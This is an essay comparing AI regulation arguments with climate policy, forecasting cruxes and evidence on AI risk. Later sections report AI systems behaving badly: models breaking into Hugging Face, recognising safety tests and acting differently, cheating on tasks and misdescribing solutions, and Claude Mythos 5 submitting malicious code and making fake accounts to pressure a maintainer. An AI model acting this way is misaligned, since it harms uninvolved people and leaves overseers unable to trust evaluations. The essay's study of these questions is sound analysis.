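One argument against regulating AI comes directly from the climate debate. In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel adapts a framework that Fred Smith, the founder of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, devised in 1997 to oppose the Kyoto Protocol. Smith wrote it up as the conclusion of the institute's *The Costs of Kyoto* and presented it to Congress in his *Testimony before the Subcommittee on Energy and Environment*.

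The framework has three stages:

- **Scientific.** Is the danger real? Smith asked whether people were significantly warming the planet. Broughel asks whether anyone can build AGI, and when.
- **Economic.** How much harm would it do?
- **Political.** Could a policy prevent the harm, and at what cost?

Governments can choose between prevention, which relies on regulation, and resilience, which relies on markets and economic growth to help society cope with whatever happens. Smith compared hurricanes in Florida with similar storms in Bangladesh. Few Floridians die because they have early warnings and cars to escape in, and they have money to rebuild afterwards. To build resilience, Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for defences, while Smith mostly wanted them to deregulate and privatise.

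### Does resilience win by default?

Broughel combines the possible answers into eight scenarios. He judges resilience the better choice in four of them: AGI is impossible, AGI is harmless, or the risk is moderate or existential but no policy can prevent it. He calls the choice a tie in the other four, where a policy can prevent a moderate or existential risk at a high or low cost. Because prevention is never the better choice, he concludes that resilience should be the default.

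The count leaves out how likely each scenario is and how much is at stake in it. Suppose a law costs $100 billion and does no good in seven of the eight scenarios. In the eighth, which has a 1% chance, it prevents a catastrophe that would cause $100 trillion in damage. The law's expected benefit is $1 trillion, ten times its cost. The count also depends on how Broughel divides the scenarios. If he split "low cost" into "low" and "very low", resilience would win in four scenarios out of ten.

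The ties are also assumptions, which Broughel justifies by arguing that a pause or ban might hold back well-meaning developers and let rogue states or criminals take the lead. But a policy that backfires this way hasn't prevented the harm at low cost, so it belongs among the policies that don't work. If a low-cost policy would prevent extinction, it should beat resilience, because nobody would be left to recover after extinction.

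Smith's own method was better. He wanted to estimate how likely each outcome was, and how much harm would come from ignoring a real danger or fighting an imaginary one. But he gave no numbers, and his judgement at every stage went against Kyoto. He wrongly thought it "highly likely" that people were not significantly affecting the climate.

He also pointed out that the case for Kyoto needed four claims to be true together: people were warming the planet, the effects would be fast and catastrophic, using less energy would prevent them, and countries would cooperate. If each claim independently had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 6%. That is still higher than the 1% risk that justified heavy spending in Jones's model.

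Broughel's scientific question has also become less useful since 2023. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which shows that models can do harm whether or not they count as AGI.

### Did the United States meet its Kyoto target anyway?

Broughel adds that the United States never joined Kyoto but roughly met what would have been its target. If true, this would suggest that the treaty was unnecessary. His source is a 2013 blog post by Anthony Watts, a meteorologist. Free Beacon's *U.S. Meets Kyoto Emissions Targets Without Trying* repeated Watts's claim and noted that carbon emissions from American energy use in 2012 were the lowest since 1994.

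The treaty's baseline, however, was 1990, not 1994. American negotiators had agreed to a target of 7% below the 1990 level for 2008 to 2012 (Climate Action Tracker, 2016). The EPA's official inventory (2014) shows that emissions were well above that target, however they are measured.

| Measure | Compared with 1990 |
|---|---|
| **Kyoto target, average for 2008–2012** | **7% below** |
| All greenhouse gases, average for 2008–2012 | 8.9% above |
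| The same, minus what forests and land absorbed | 7.6% above |
| All greenhouse gases, 2012 only | 4.7% above |
| Carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels, 2012 only | 6.9% above |

On average, the country emitted about 990 million tonnes a year more than its target, an overshoot of 17%. Emissions fell after 2007, but EPA's *Climate Change Indicators* attributes the early decline partly to the recession and the later decline largely to gas and renewables replacing dirtier fuels. The Clean Power Plan would have been a better example for Broughel, because power companies met its target even though the plan never took effect.

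The countries that took part in Kyoto complied, but their compliance is weak evidence that the treaty cut emissions. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that these countries beat their combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. About 2.2 billion tonnes of that was "hot air", spare allowances that countries such as Russia and Ukraine held because their economies had collapsed after communism. With the United States and Canada included, the surplus would have been only about 1 billion tonnes smaller. The United States could therefore probably have met its target on paper by buying spare allowances, without cutting its own emissions any further.

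An AI treaty could fail in the same way. If governments capped training runs at slightly above the size companies already planned, every country would comply and nothing would change. This lesson supports doubts about whether treaties work, but it is just as useful to people who want a strict treaty. It also applies however quickly AI develops.

### How similar are the two problems?

Some supporters of AI regulation also use climate as a model. Steve Newman argues in *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023) that both problems involve many different harms with one underlying cause, greenhouse gases for climate and growing capabilities for AI, and that both will require governments to act together. He also lists several differences, and most of the comparisons in the table draw on his list.

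| | Climate change | AI misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Thermometers and emissions inventories | No reliable test |
| Speed | Decades | Possibly years |
| Reversibility | Warming lasts for centuries, but late action still helps | Late action may be useless after a loss of control |
| Number of actors | Billions of emitters | A handful of frontier developers |
| Industry's stance | Few fossil fuel companies acknowledged the problem for decades | Many company leaders warn of the danger |
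| Cost of precaution | Trillions of dollars of new equipment | Low for compliance, possibly very high for delay |
| Cheap substitute | Solar power | None yet |

**Measurement.** Checking the Kyoto claim took a few numbers from one official table, but nobody could check a company's claim to have made its models 7% less misaligned. That is why AI rules so often rely on a proxy such as computing power.

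Governments took 23 years to get from voluntary goals for rich countries in Rio to national targets for nearly every country in Paris. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* calls AI "climate change on steroids" because some experts expect catastrophic risks within the next several years. It applies Weitzman's argument that even a small chance of ruin can justify a strong response. The argument holds for AI, since past experience is an even worse guide to AI than to the climate. But it also applies to some of the remedies for AI risk, which carry dangers that a carbon tax does not. Broughel warns that global surveillance to prevent dangerous AI could lead to worldwide totalitarian government, which he regards as an existential threat in itself.

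In *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), Newman, who has spent most of a career on climate, argues that campaigners were wrong to treat 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, because the science pointed to many separate thresholds and every fraction of a degree mattered. Newman thinks most AI risks also grow gradually, with one big exception, the point at which AI could escape human control. A government can cut emissions ten years late and still limit warming, but it may achieve nothing by restricting AI after losing control of it.

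*Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that AI may be an easier problem than climate change because there are only a few frontier developers. But a single holdout can matter more in AI. If nine out of ten equal emitters stop, emissions fall by 90%, whereas if nine out of ten AI developers stop and the tenth builds the same dangerous system a year later, the others may only have postponed the catastrophe.

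**Industry's stance.** Newman saw an advantage in the fact that many people in the AI industry acknowledged the danger. Climate campaigners had spent decades trying to get oil companies to admit there was a problem. Three years after Newman wrote, the advantage looks smaller, because the heads of AI companies readily describe the danger and continue to build more capable models.

Newman expects AI safety measures to cost a trivial amount compared with replacing the world's energy system, but he says in a footnote that this ignores the opportunities people would lose by not rushing ahead, which may outweigh the expense. A household that switches from coal to solar power still has electricity, but a patient who needs a drug that only better AI could discover would go without it during a pause in AI development.

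Newman doubts that safe AI will ever become cheaper than unsafe AI the way solar power became cheaper than coal. He may be too pessimistic about faults that customers can see. Few businesses would choose a coding agent that breaks into other companies' computers, so developers have a commercial reason to fix that fault. But customers can't tell whether a model has a hidden goal, so they won't pay extra for a model without one.

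People also disagree about whether a solution to AI misalignment already exists. Solar panels were on sale in 1975, at about 400 times their 2023 price, so the main task was to make a known technology cheaper. In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren thinks the main obstacle in AI, as in climate, is political will. The post quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who says there are about 40 known measures, none especially hard, that would probably remove most of the misalignment risk. If he is right, climate is a good guide, because the problem is getting companies and governments to do what researchers already recommend. But if very capable systems need a method that nobody has discovered, forcing companies to adopt the known measures will not be enough.

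### What can each side learn?

**Rules may cost less than companies expect.** *Benefits & Costs of Kyoto* (1999) describes forecasts, made before Kyoto took effect, that put its cost to the United States anywhere from negligible to "economic disarmament". Regulators and industry have often overestimated the cost of environmental rules, so legislators should be wary of alarming forecasts of what AI audits or incident reports would cost. This lesson favours intervention, and it holds even if we don't have decades to act.

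Environmental rules were often cheap because companies found unexpected ways to pollute less, but an AI company may find an unexpected way to stay under a computing threshold while its models become more dangerous. The threshold would then be cheap to comply with but would fail to reduce the danger. The climate record is also little help in estimating the cost of delaying AI, because clean energy replaced the fossil fuels that governments wanted to restrict.

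**The worst forecasts may be wrong.** Response sceptics can reasonably point out that the most extreme warming now looks less likely than it did. But those forecasts fell over decades, partly because China and other countries built so much clean energy, so the fall doesn't show that people could safely have ignored the warnings. Estimates of the damage from a given amount of warming also rose over the same period. Many forecasts of AI progress have been too low, as those about mathematics were in the 2022 tournament. The chance of an AI catastrophe may still be lower than people fear, but governments may not have decades to find out.

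**Failed deadlines damage a cause.** A commenter on Newman's essay thought the climate movement was mostly an example of what to avoid. The commenter argued that if campaigners tell every generation that the world has 15 years left, people eventually notice that the disaster hasn't happened. The commenter credited most of the progress to obscure officials who approved subsidies for solar panels and then left the market alone.

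The criticism of deadlines is fair, and AI campaigners who give dates for superintelligence run the same risk. But the commenter separates subsidies from politics too sharply. German politicians had to pass the solar subsidies and defend their cost to voters, which is easier when a movement is demanding action.

**Technology can do more than a treaty.** The spread of cheap solar panels supports the case for paying for better technology instead of restricting AI, though it took government subsidies and several decades. The closest equivalent in AI may be machine-checked proofs that software behaves as specified. Governments could buy these proofs for hospitals and power companies while the proofs are still expensive, much as Germany subsidised solar power before it was cheap. But the proofs could come too late if dangerous models arrive within a few years.

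**People can prepare for harm while still trying to prevent it.** In 1992 Al Gore called the belief that people could adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness". He had changed his mind by 2008, but *Notes from the other existential risk* argues that the delay left many places without protection when they needed it. AI campaigners could make the same mistake if they treat Kapoor and Narayanan's proposals as a distraction from restricting developers. The lesson applies best to harms that society can survive, such as cyberattacks, and least well to a permanent loss of control.

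**Rivals can change.** Many climate campaigners once saw China as an obstacle to climate action, especially after the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009. China now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. That should encourage people who want an AI agreement with Beijing, but the change took more than a decade, and Chinese companies could profit from selling panels. They can't yet make a comparable profit from making AI safer.

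**Some laws are easier to undo than their opponents fear.** Smith warned that a commitment made at Kyoto would be as hard to remove as the fuel economy rules for American cars. American climate policy has since proved easier to reverse, as shown by the exits from the Paris Agreement and the repeal of the endangerment finding. Germany's price guarantees for solar power lasted much longer because the government had promised them to particular producers. An AI law that creates no such promises may be fairly easy to repeal, which weakens the argument for waiting because laws are hard to undo. But that ease of repeal should also worry anyone relying on a law to restrain AI companies for decades.

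**People judge a problem by whether they like its remedy.** Campbell and Kay's experiments concerned climate and crime, but the same bias could easily affect opinions about AI. Smith strongly opposed limits on energy use and found reasons to doubt the science, the harm and the remedy. Conversely, someone who already wants to weaken large technology companies may be too quick to believe that their products will kill everyone. It would help if people estimated the risk before looking at any proposed law and explained any later change to their estimate.

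**A crisis may not be enough.** Broughel would generally wait for AI risks to emerge before dealing with them. He accepts that this may not work for existential risks, but presumes there would be early signs. Climate disasters are a discouraging precedent. *Notes from the other existential risk* observes that neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to changes that matched the scale of the problem. It draws on the writer Roman Krznaric, who thinks rapid change takes a crisis, a movement that challenges the people in charge, and ideas ready to replace the old ones. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, many people were shocked, but some played the incident down because OpenAI had switched off the models' guardrails for the test.

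This lesson supports acting before a disaster, because waiting for a warning is riskier if governments may ignore it. But AI may differ from climate here too, because an attack by an AI system has a more obvious culprit than a flood does. Less than three months after the Hugging Face break-in, AI companies had signed the White House Accord, although Congress has not yet passed binding rules.

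## What evidence would change minds about AI?

The Hugging Face break-in alarmed some people but not others who had read the same reports. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out in advance which events would change people's minds. It brought together people who strongly disagreed about the danger of AI to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

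### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from its 2022 tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their reasoning well. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The institute began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

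The two groups worked on the project through April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. The groups argued on an online forum. Members of opposite groups also met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's views. The sceptics also questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

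The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring, after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything they had heard from the sceptics.

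The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated how likely the event was and how it would affect their main forecast. The table shows the median chance of existential catastrophe that each group would give if the event happened and if it didn't.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: if it happens | Sceptics: if not | Worried: if it happens | Worried: if not |
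|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 0.10% | 25% | 23% |
| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 1% | 0.02% | 28% | 17% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 0.10% | 0.10% | 6% | 32% |
| Governments enforce an international pause of at least six months | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% | 22% |
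| The US government requires tests before release | 0.10% | 0.10% | 21% | 21% |
| AI solves novel maths problems | 0.12% | 0.10% | 20% | 24% |

The METR question did the most to narrow the gap between the groups' estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic whose estimate is 0.2% and a worried participant whose estimate is 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the worried participant's estimate would rise much more than the sceptic's. If METR found nothing by 2030, the gap would shrink to about 19 points. On average, learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap, mainly because the worried participant's estimate would fall if METR found nothing.

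The pause and testing rows are weak evidence about whether those policies work, because most participants seem to have considered what else would be true in a world that had adopted them. Governments that could agree on a pause would probably also be taking the danger seriously in other ways, while a testing law might be a sign that something had gone wrong.

### Why so little moved

In a survey at the end of the project, each group could list the other side's best arguments much as the other side would have put them. Some participants still complained that their opponents had misread them, but misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain most of the gap.

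Arithmetic explains some of this. Suppose a finding is five times as likely in a world where AI will cause a catastrophe as in one where it won't. It should raise an estimate of 20% to about 56%, but an estimate of 0.1% only to about 0.5%. To bring someone from 0.1% to 10%, the finding would have to be about 110 times as likely in the first world as in the second. To be consistent, a person's present estimate must also equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%.

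The groups also wanted different evidence. The sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical argument and cared most about demonstrations, such as an AI system seeking power or swinging an election on its own. The worried group cared more about progress in alignment research. A sound theoretical solution would have cut their median estimate from 25% to 2%, but would not have changed the median sceptic's estimate. The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. That may be reasonable, since a trusted colleague who changes sides has probably learned something, but it makes a group slow to change its view if its members are all waiting for one another.

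Much of the dispute was about dates. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When the organisers asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the median was 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. No event before 2030 is likely to settle which starting point is better.

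These results come from 22 people whom the institute chose because they disagreed. The organisers also asked about one event at a time, so nobody knows how participants would have responded to several surprises together, as happened in 2026.

The sceptics in the project doubted the size of the risk, which is different from opposing intervention. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. So even if the two groups had come to agree on the size of the risk, we would have learned little about which laws they supported.

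### Findings that should change minds

A similar exercise about policy would need a crux for each layer of the dispute. The table lists some possible cruxes, using "opponents" for people who oppose intervention and "supporters" for people who favor it.

| Layer | Should move opponents | Should move supporters | Evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Models in ordinary use repeatedly misbehave and hide it, even after training meant to stop them | Several generations of stronger models behave well under monitoring they can't detect | Break-ins during tests at several organisations, one of which went unnoticed for seven months; no catastrophe |
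| Tractability | Companies under a disclosure law fix dangerous faults faster than comparable companies outside it | Companies publish more but behave as before | Very little; SB 53 is less than a year old, and Anthropic was publishing risk reports before it |
| Backfire | A demanding rule takes effect and frontier work stays where it is | Researchers and computing power move to less careful developers | Companies haven't left California over SB 53, but it demands little |
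| Cost | New treatments reach patients about as quickly under the rule | The rule delays treatments that would have saved many lives | Estimates from hypothetical cases, not measured delays |
| Timing | A serious incident comes without a usable warning, or governments ignore a clear one | Warnings come early and lead to repairs before anyone suffers serious harm | Mixed; companies have changed their practices, but Congress has passed no binding rules |

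Some of these findings would be easy to misread. After a disclosure law takes effect, the number of reported incidents should rise even if models are getting safer, because companies have to report incidents they used to keep quiet. A better measure would be how long companies take to repair a fault, or how often the same fault returns in the next model. To study relocation, researchers would have to track computing power and staff, not headquarters. The cost row is the hardest to fill in, because nobody can observe the drug that a model would have discovered if it had been released. Researchers would have to compare laboratories that have the newest models with similar ones that don't.

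Voluntary measures already provide some evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Paul Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). This should make opponents of intervention less confident that voluntary testing can replace a legal duty, though it doesn't show that testing would have made the model safer. The next month, OpenAI announced that it would stop training frontier models on the live internet because of the risks, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). This supports the view that companies will correct their own mistakes, but the support would be stronger if OpenAI had made the change before its models reached the open internet in July.

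### Whose forecasts have held up?

While we wait for findings like these, we could give more weight to people whose earlier forecasts were accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

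| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
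| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers in late 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

Todd expected faster AI progress than most, but his forecasts on the first two questions were still far off. In early 2025, it was unclear whether a recent speed-up would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

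This record weakens one of the sceptics' arguments in the 2023 project, that very capable AI would take much longer to develop than the experts thought. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and Todd found that superforecasters and the public had done worst. But the sceptics also argued that killing everyone is extremely difficult and that people would probably learn to control AI, and a maths score has no bearing on either claim. The last row of the table supports the view of Kapoor, Narayanan and others who expect the economy to absorb new capabilities slowly.

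Forecasters have changed their forecasts about AI, though not by much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as AI that can outperform a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039. The median superforecaster said 2047.

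Those dates may already be too late. The same experts and superforecasters expected the longest software task that AI could reliably complete to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a model at three hours and six minutes. But the definition covers every desk job in the economy, and success at maths and software may not carry over to all of them. Superforecasters had expected AI to have less overall impact by 2040 than the experts did, but over nine months they raised their estimate about twice as much, narrowing the gap.

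### Why faster progress doesn't settle the policy question

People who underestimated AI may not now support restricting it. In the survey, the superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did, yet more of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years (70%, compared with 58% of the experts and 42% of the public).

In the 2023 project, both groups thought it unlikely that AI would solve novel maths problems by 2030. AI has since solved hundreds of them. Yet the participants had said that this would barely affect their estimates, and the worried group's median would have been slightly lower if AI solved such problems than if it didn't. They were apparently much more interested in AI's goals, and whether people can stop it, than in how good it is at maths.

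Faster progress affects several terms in the inequality. It may raise p, the chance of catastrophe, because developers have less time to fix problems. It also increases the benefits lost through delay if AI would otherwise produce cures sooner. Suppose a licensing law would remove 10% of a 1% risk, making it worth up to 0.1% of the loss from a catastrophe. If faster progress doubles the risk, the law is worth up to 0.2%. But if the benefits lost through delay also double, the law's supporters and opponents should keep their positions. Rapid progress can also make a law less effective, as when an equally capable model can be trained within a year using less computing than the law's threshold, and it leaves less time to wait for a warning.

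AI progress is more informative when forecasters have connected a capability to a particular harm. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced a study of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters, who thought recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts had not expected AI to cross one critical threshold until 2030, but it had done so by early 2025. Someone who opposed controls on biological misuse because AI seemed years away from that threshold should have reconsidered.

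Even specialists disagree about what a given capability implies for misalignment. METR (2025) and the institute surveyed 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about AI that automates AI research. METR noted that some people expect AI to transform the economy, while others doubt the effects would be so dramatic.

AI may soon help with some of these forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans at ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is not yet clear how well they handle conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Most questions in this dispute are conditional, because legislators need to know how the risk would change if a particular bill passed.

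### Models that recognise tests

Findings that should reassure supporters of intervention are becoming harder to obtain. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The institute also warned that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when it is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

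A model may consider whether it is being tested without behaving differently. Anthropic found that such awareness shaped choices more often in Mythos 5.2 than in its earlier models, but cheema points out that the company barely estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

A small independent experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 also misdescribed some of its solutions, which made it look more honest at first than it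 was. peralice ran the experiment in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that a test would expose it 80% of the time. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 2%. But if the model usually recognises the test and behaves well, the test might expose the goal only 10% of the time, and a pass would lower the chance only to about 9%. A failure is informative in both cases, so tests can alarm an opponent of intervention more easily than they can reassure a supporter.

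Supporters shouldn't count every failed test as proof of danger and every passed test as proof of deception, because then nothing a company published could change their minds. They should say which results they would trust, such as a long record of good behaviour in real work, since nobody could have staged it, or a test on which models behave the same whether or not someone tells them it is a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes several methods besides fixed tests, including monitoring models in training and in use, and audits that search for bad behaviour.

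The worst case is a catastrophe without warning, because the decisive finding would arrive too late to use. Companies can't observe the failures they have missed, but they can estimate how many there are. If a company secretly planted ten faults and its monitors caught eight, it could assume that they catch about 80% of real ones. If they had also caught four real faults, the company should suspect that they had missed a fifth. Faults that a model is trying to hide may be harder to catch than planted ones, so the true number could be higher. Still, if a company's monitors catch only three of ten planted faults, a year in which they detect no real ones is weak evidence that the company's models are safe.

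### One incident, two readings

People who agree on what happened can also disagree about what it means. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in some AISI test runs. In the worst of these, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) called this a serious incident, although it caused no real-world harm.

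An opponent of new laws can blame the test conditions, because the model ran without safeguards and had internet access. The model also often reasoned that its targets were simulated, so the opponent can argue that it was confused and that testers need better sandboxes. A supporter of new laws can answer that the model attacked a real person who had nothing to do with the task.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. They found that the model gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. These results count against the idea that the model was simply confused, since a confused model should give the same wrong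 answer when asked. They also don't show a long-term plan to escape control.

Even AISI and Anthropic, which both investigated the incident, disagreed about whether later models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if it came from training, but may not if it came from test awareness.

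More dramatic events might not produce agreement. The 2023 project included two similar questions about AI causing a series of increasingly deadly incidents by 2030. When the worried group spent ten minutes on one version, their median forecast of the chance of existential catastrophe rose to 37% if the incidents happened. When they spent about an hour on the other, it fell to 17%, lower than if no such incidents occurred. Deaths would show that AI is dangerous, but they might also frighten governments into controlling it. Some worried participants similarly thought it would be good news if METR found dangerous abilities by 2030, because that would mean the tests worked.

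People could reduce this problem by writing down how they would interpret an event before it happens, as companies do in if-then commitments. An opponent might say, "If models from two companies attack outsiders during ordinary work next year, I'll support mandatory audits." A supporter might agree to drop a licensing proposal if independent monitors find no such attack in three years. Committing in advance also protects against solution aversion, because people have to judge the evidence before they know whose preferred remedy it will favour.

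### Facts and values

Most of the public argument about AI risk seems to be about facts. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses the arguments that leading figures made on Lex Fridman's podcast for optimism or pessimism about extinction, jobs and human relationships. It concludes that they disagree mainly about predictions and about cause and effect, and much less about morals. Evidence can in principle settle a prediction. But guests debating how dangerous AI is have little reason to bring up their moral differences, which matter more once someone proposes a law.

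We can tell the two kinds of disagreement apart by imagining that both people accept the same numbers. Anna and Ben disagree about how much of the risk a licensing law would remove. If a good study settled that question, they would probably agree about the law, so their disagreement is about facts.

Now suppose two other people agree that a law would delay AI by a year and cut the chance of extinction by 0.05 percentage points, and that AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths. One counts only people alive today, so the delay would have to cut the risk by 0.075 points to be worthwhile, and she opposes the law. The other also counts 8 billion future people, which lowers the threshold to 0.038 points, so he supports it. More evidence about AI may not settle their disagreement, because they disagree about whose interests matter.

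Evidence is unlikely to settle disagreements about public consent, the right to publish a model, or whether it is worse for a government to cause a disaster than to fail to prevent one.

Many disputes about AI regulation mix predictions with value judgements. Someone who says that regulators will abuse their power is making a prediction, which researchers can check against how governments have used similar powers. The same person may also think that such abuse is worse than an equal amount of harm done by a company, which is a value judgement. A temporary law with outside monitoring could test the prediction, and anyone who opposes regulation only because they expect abuse should be willing to try it. People who object to regulators having the power at all will oppose the law even if the trial goes well.
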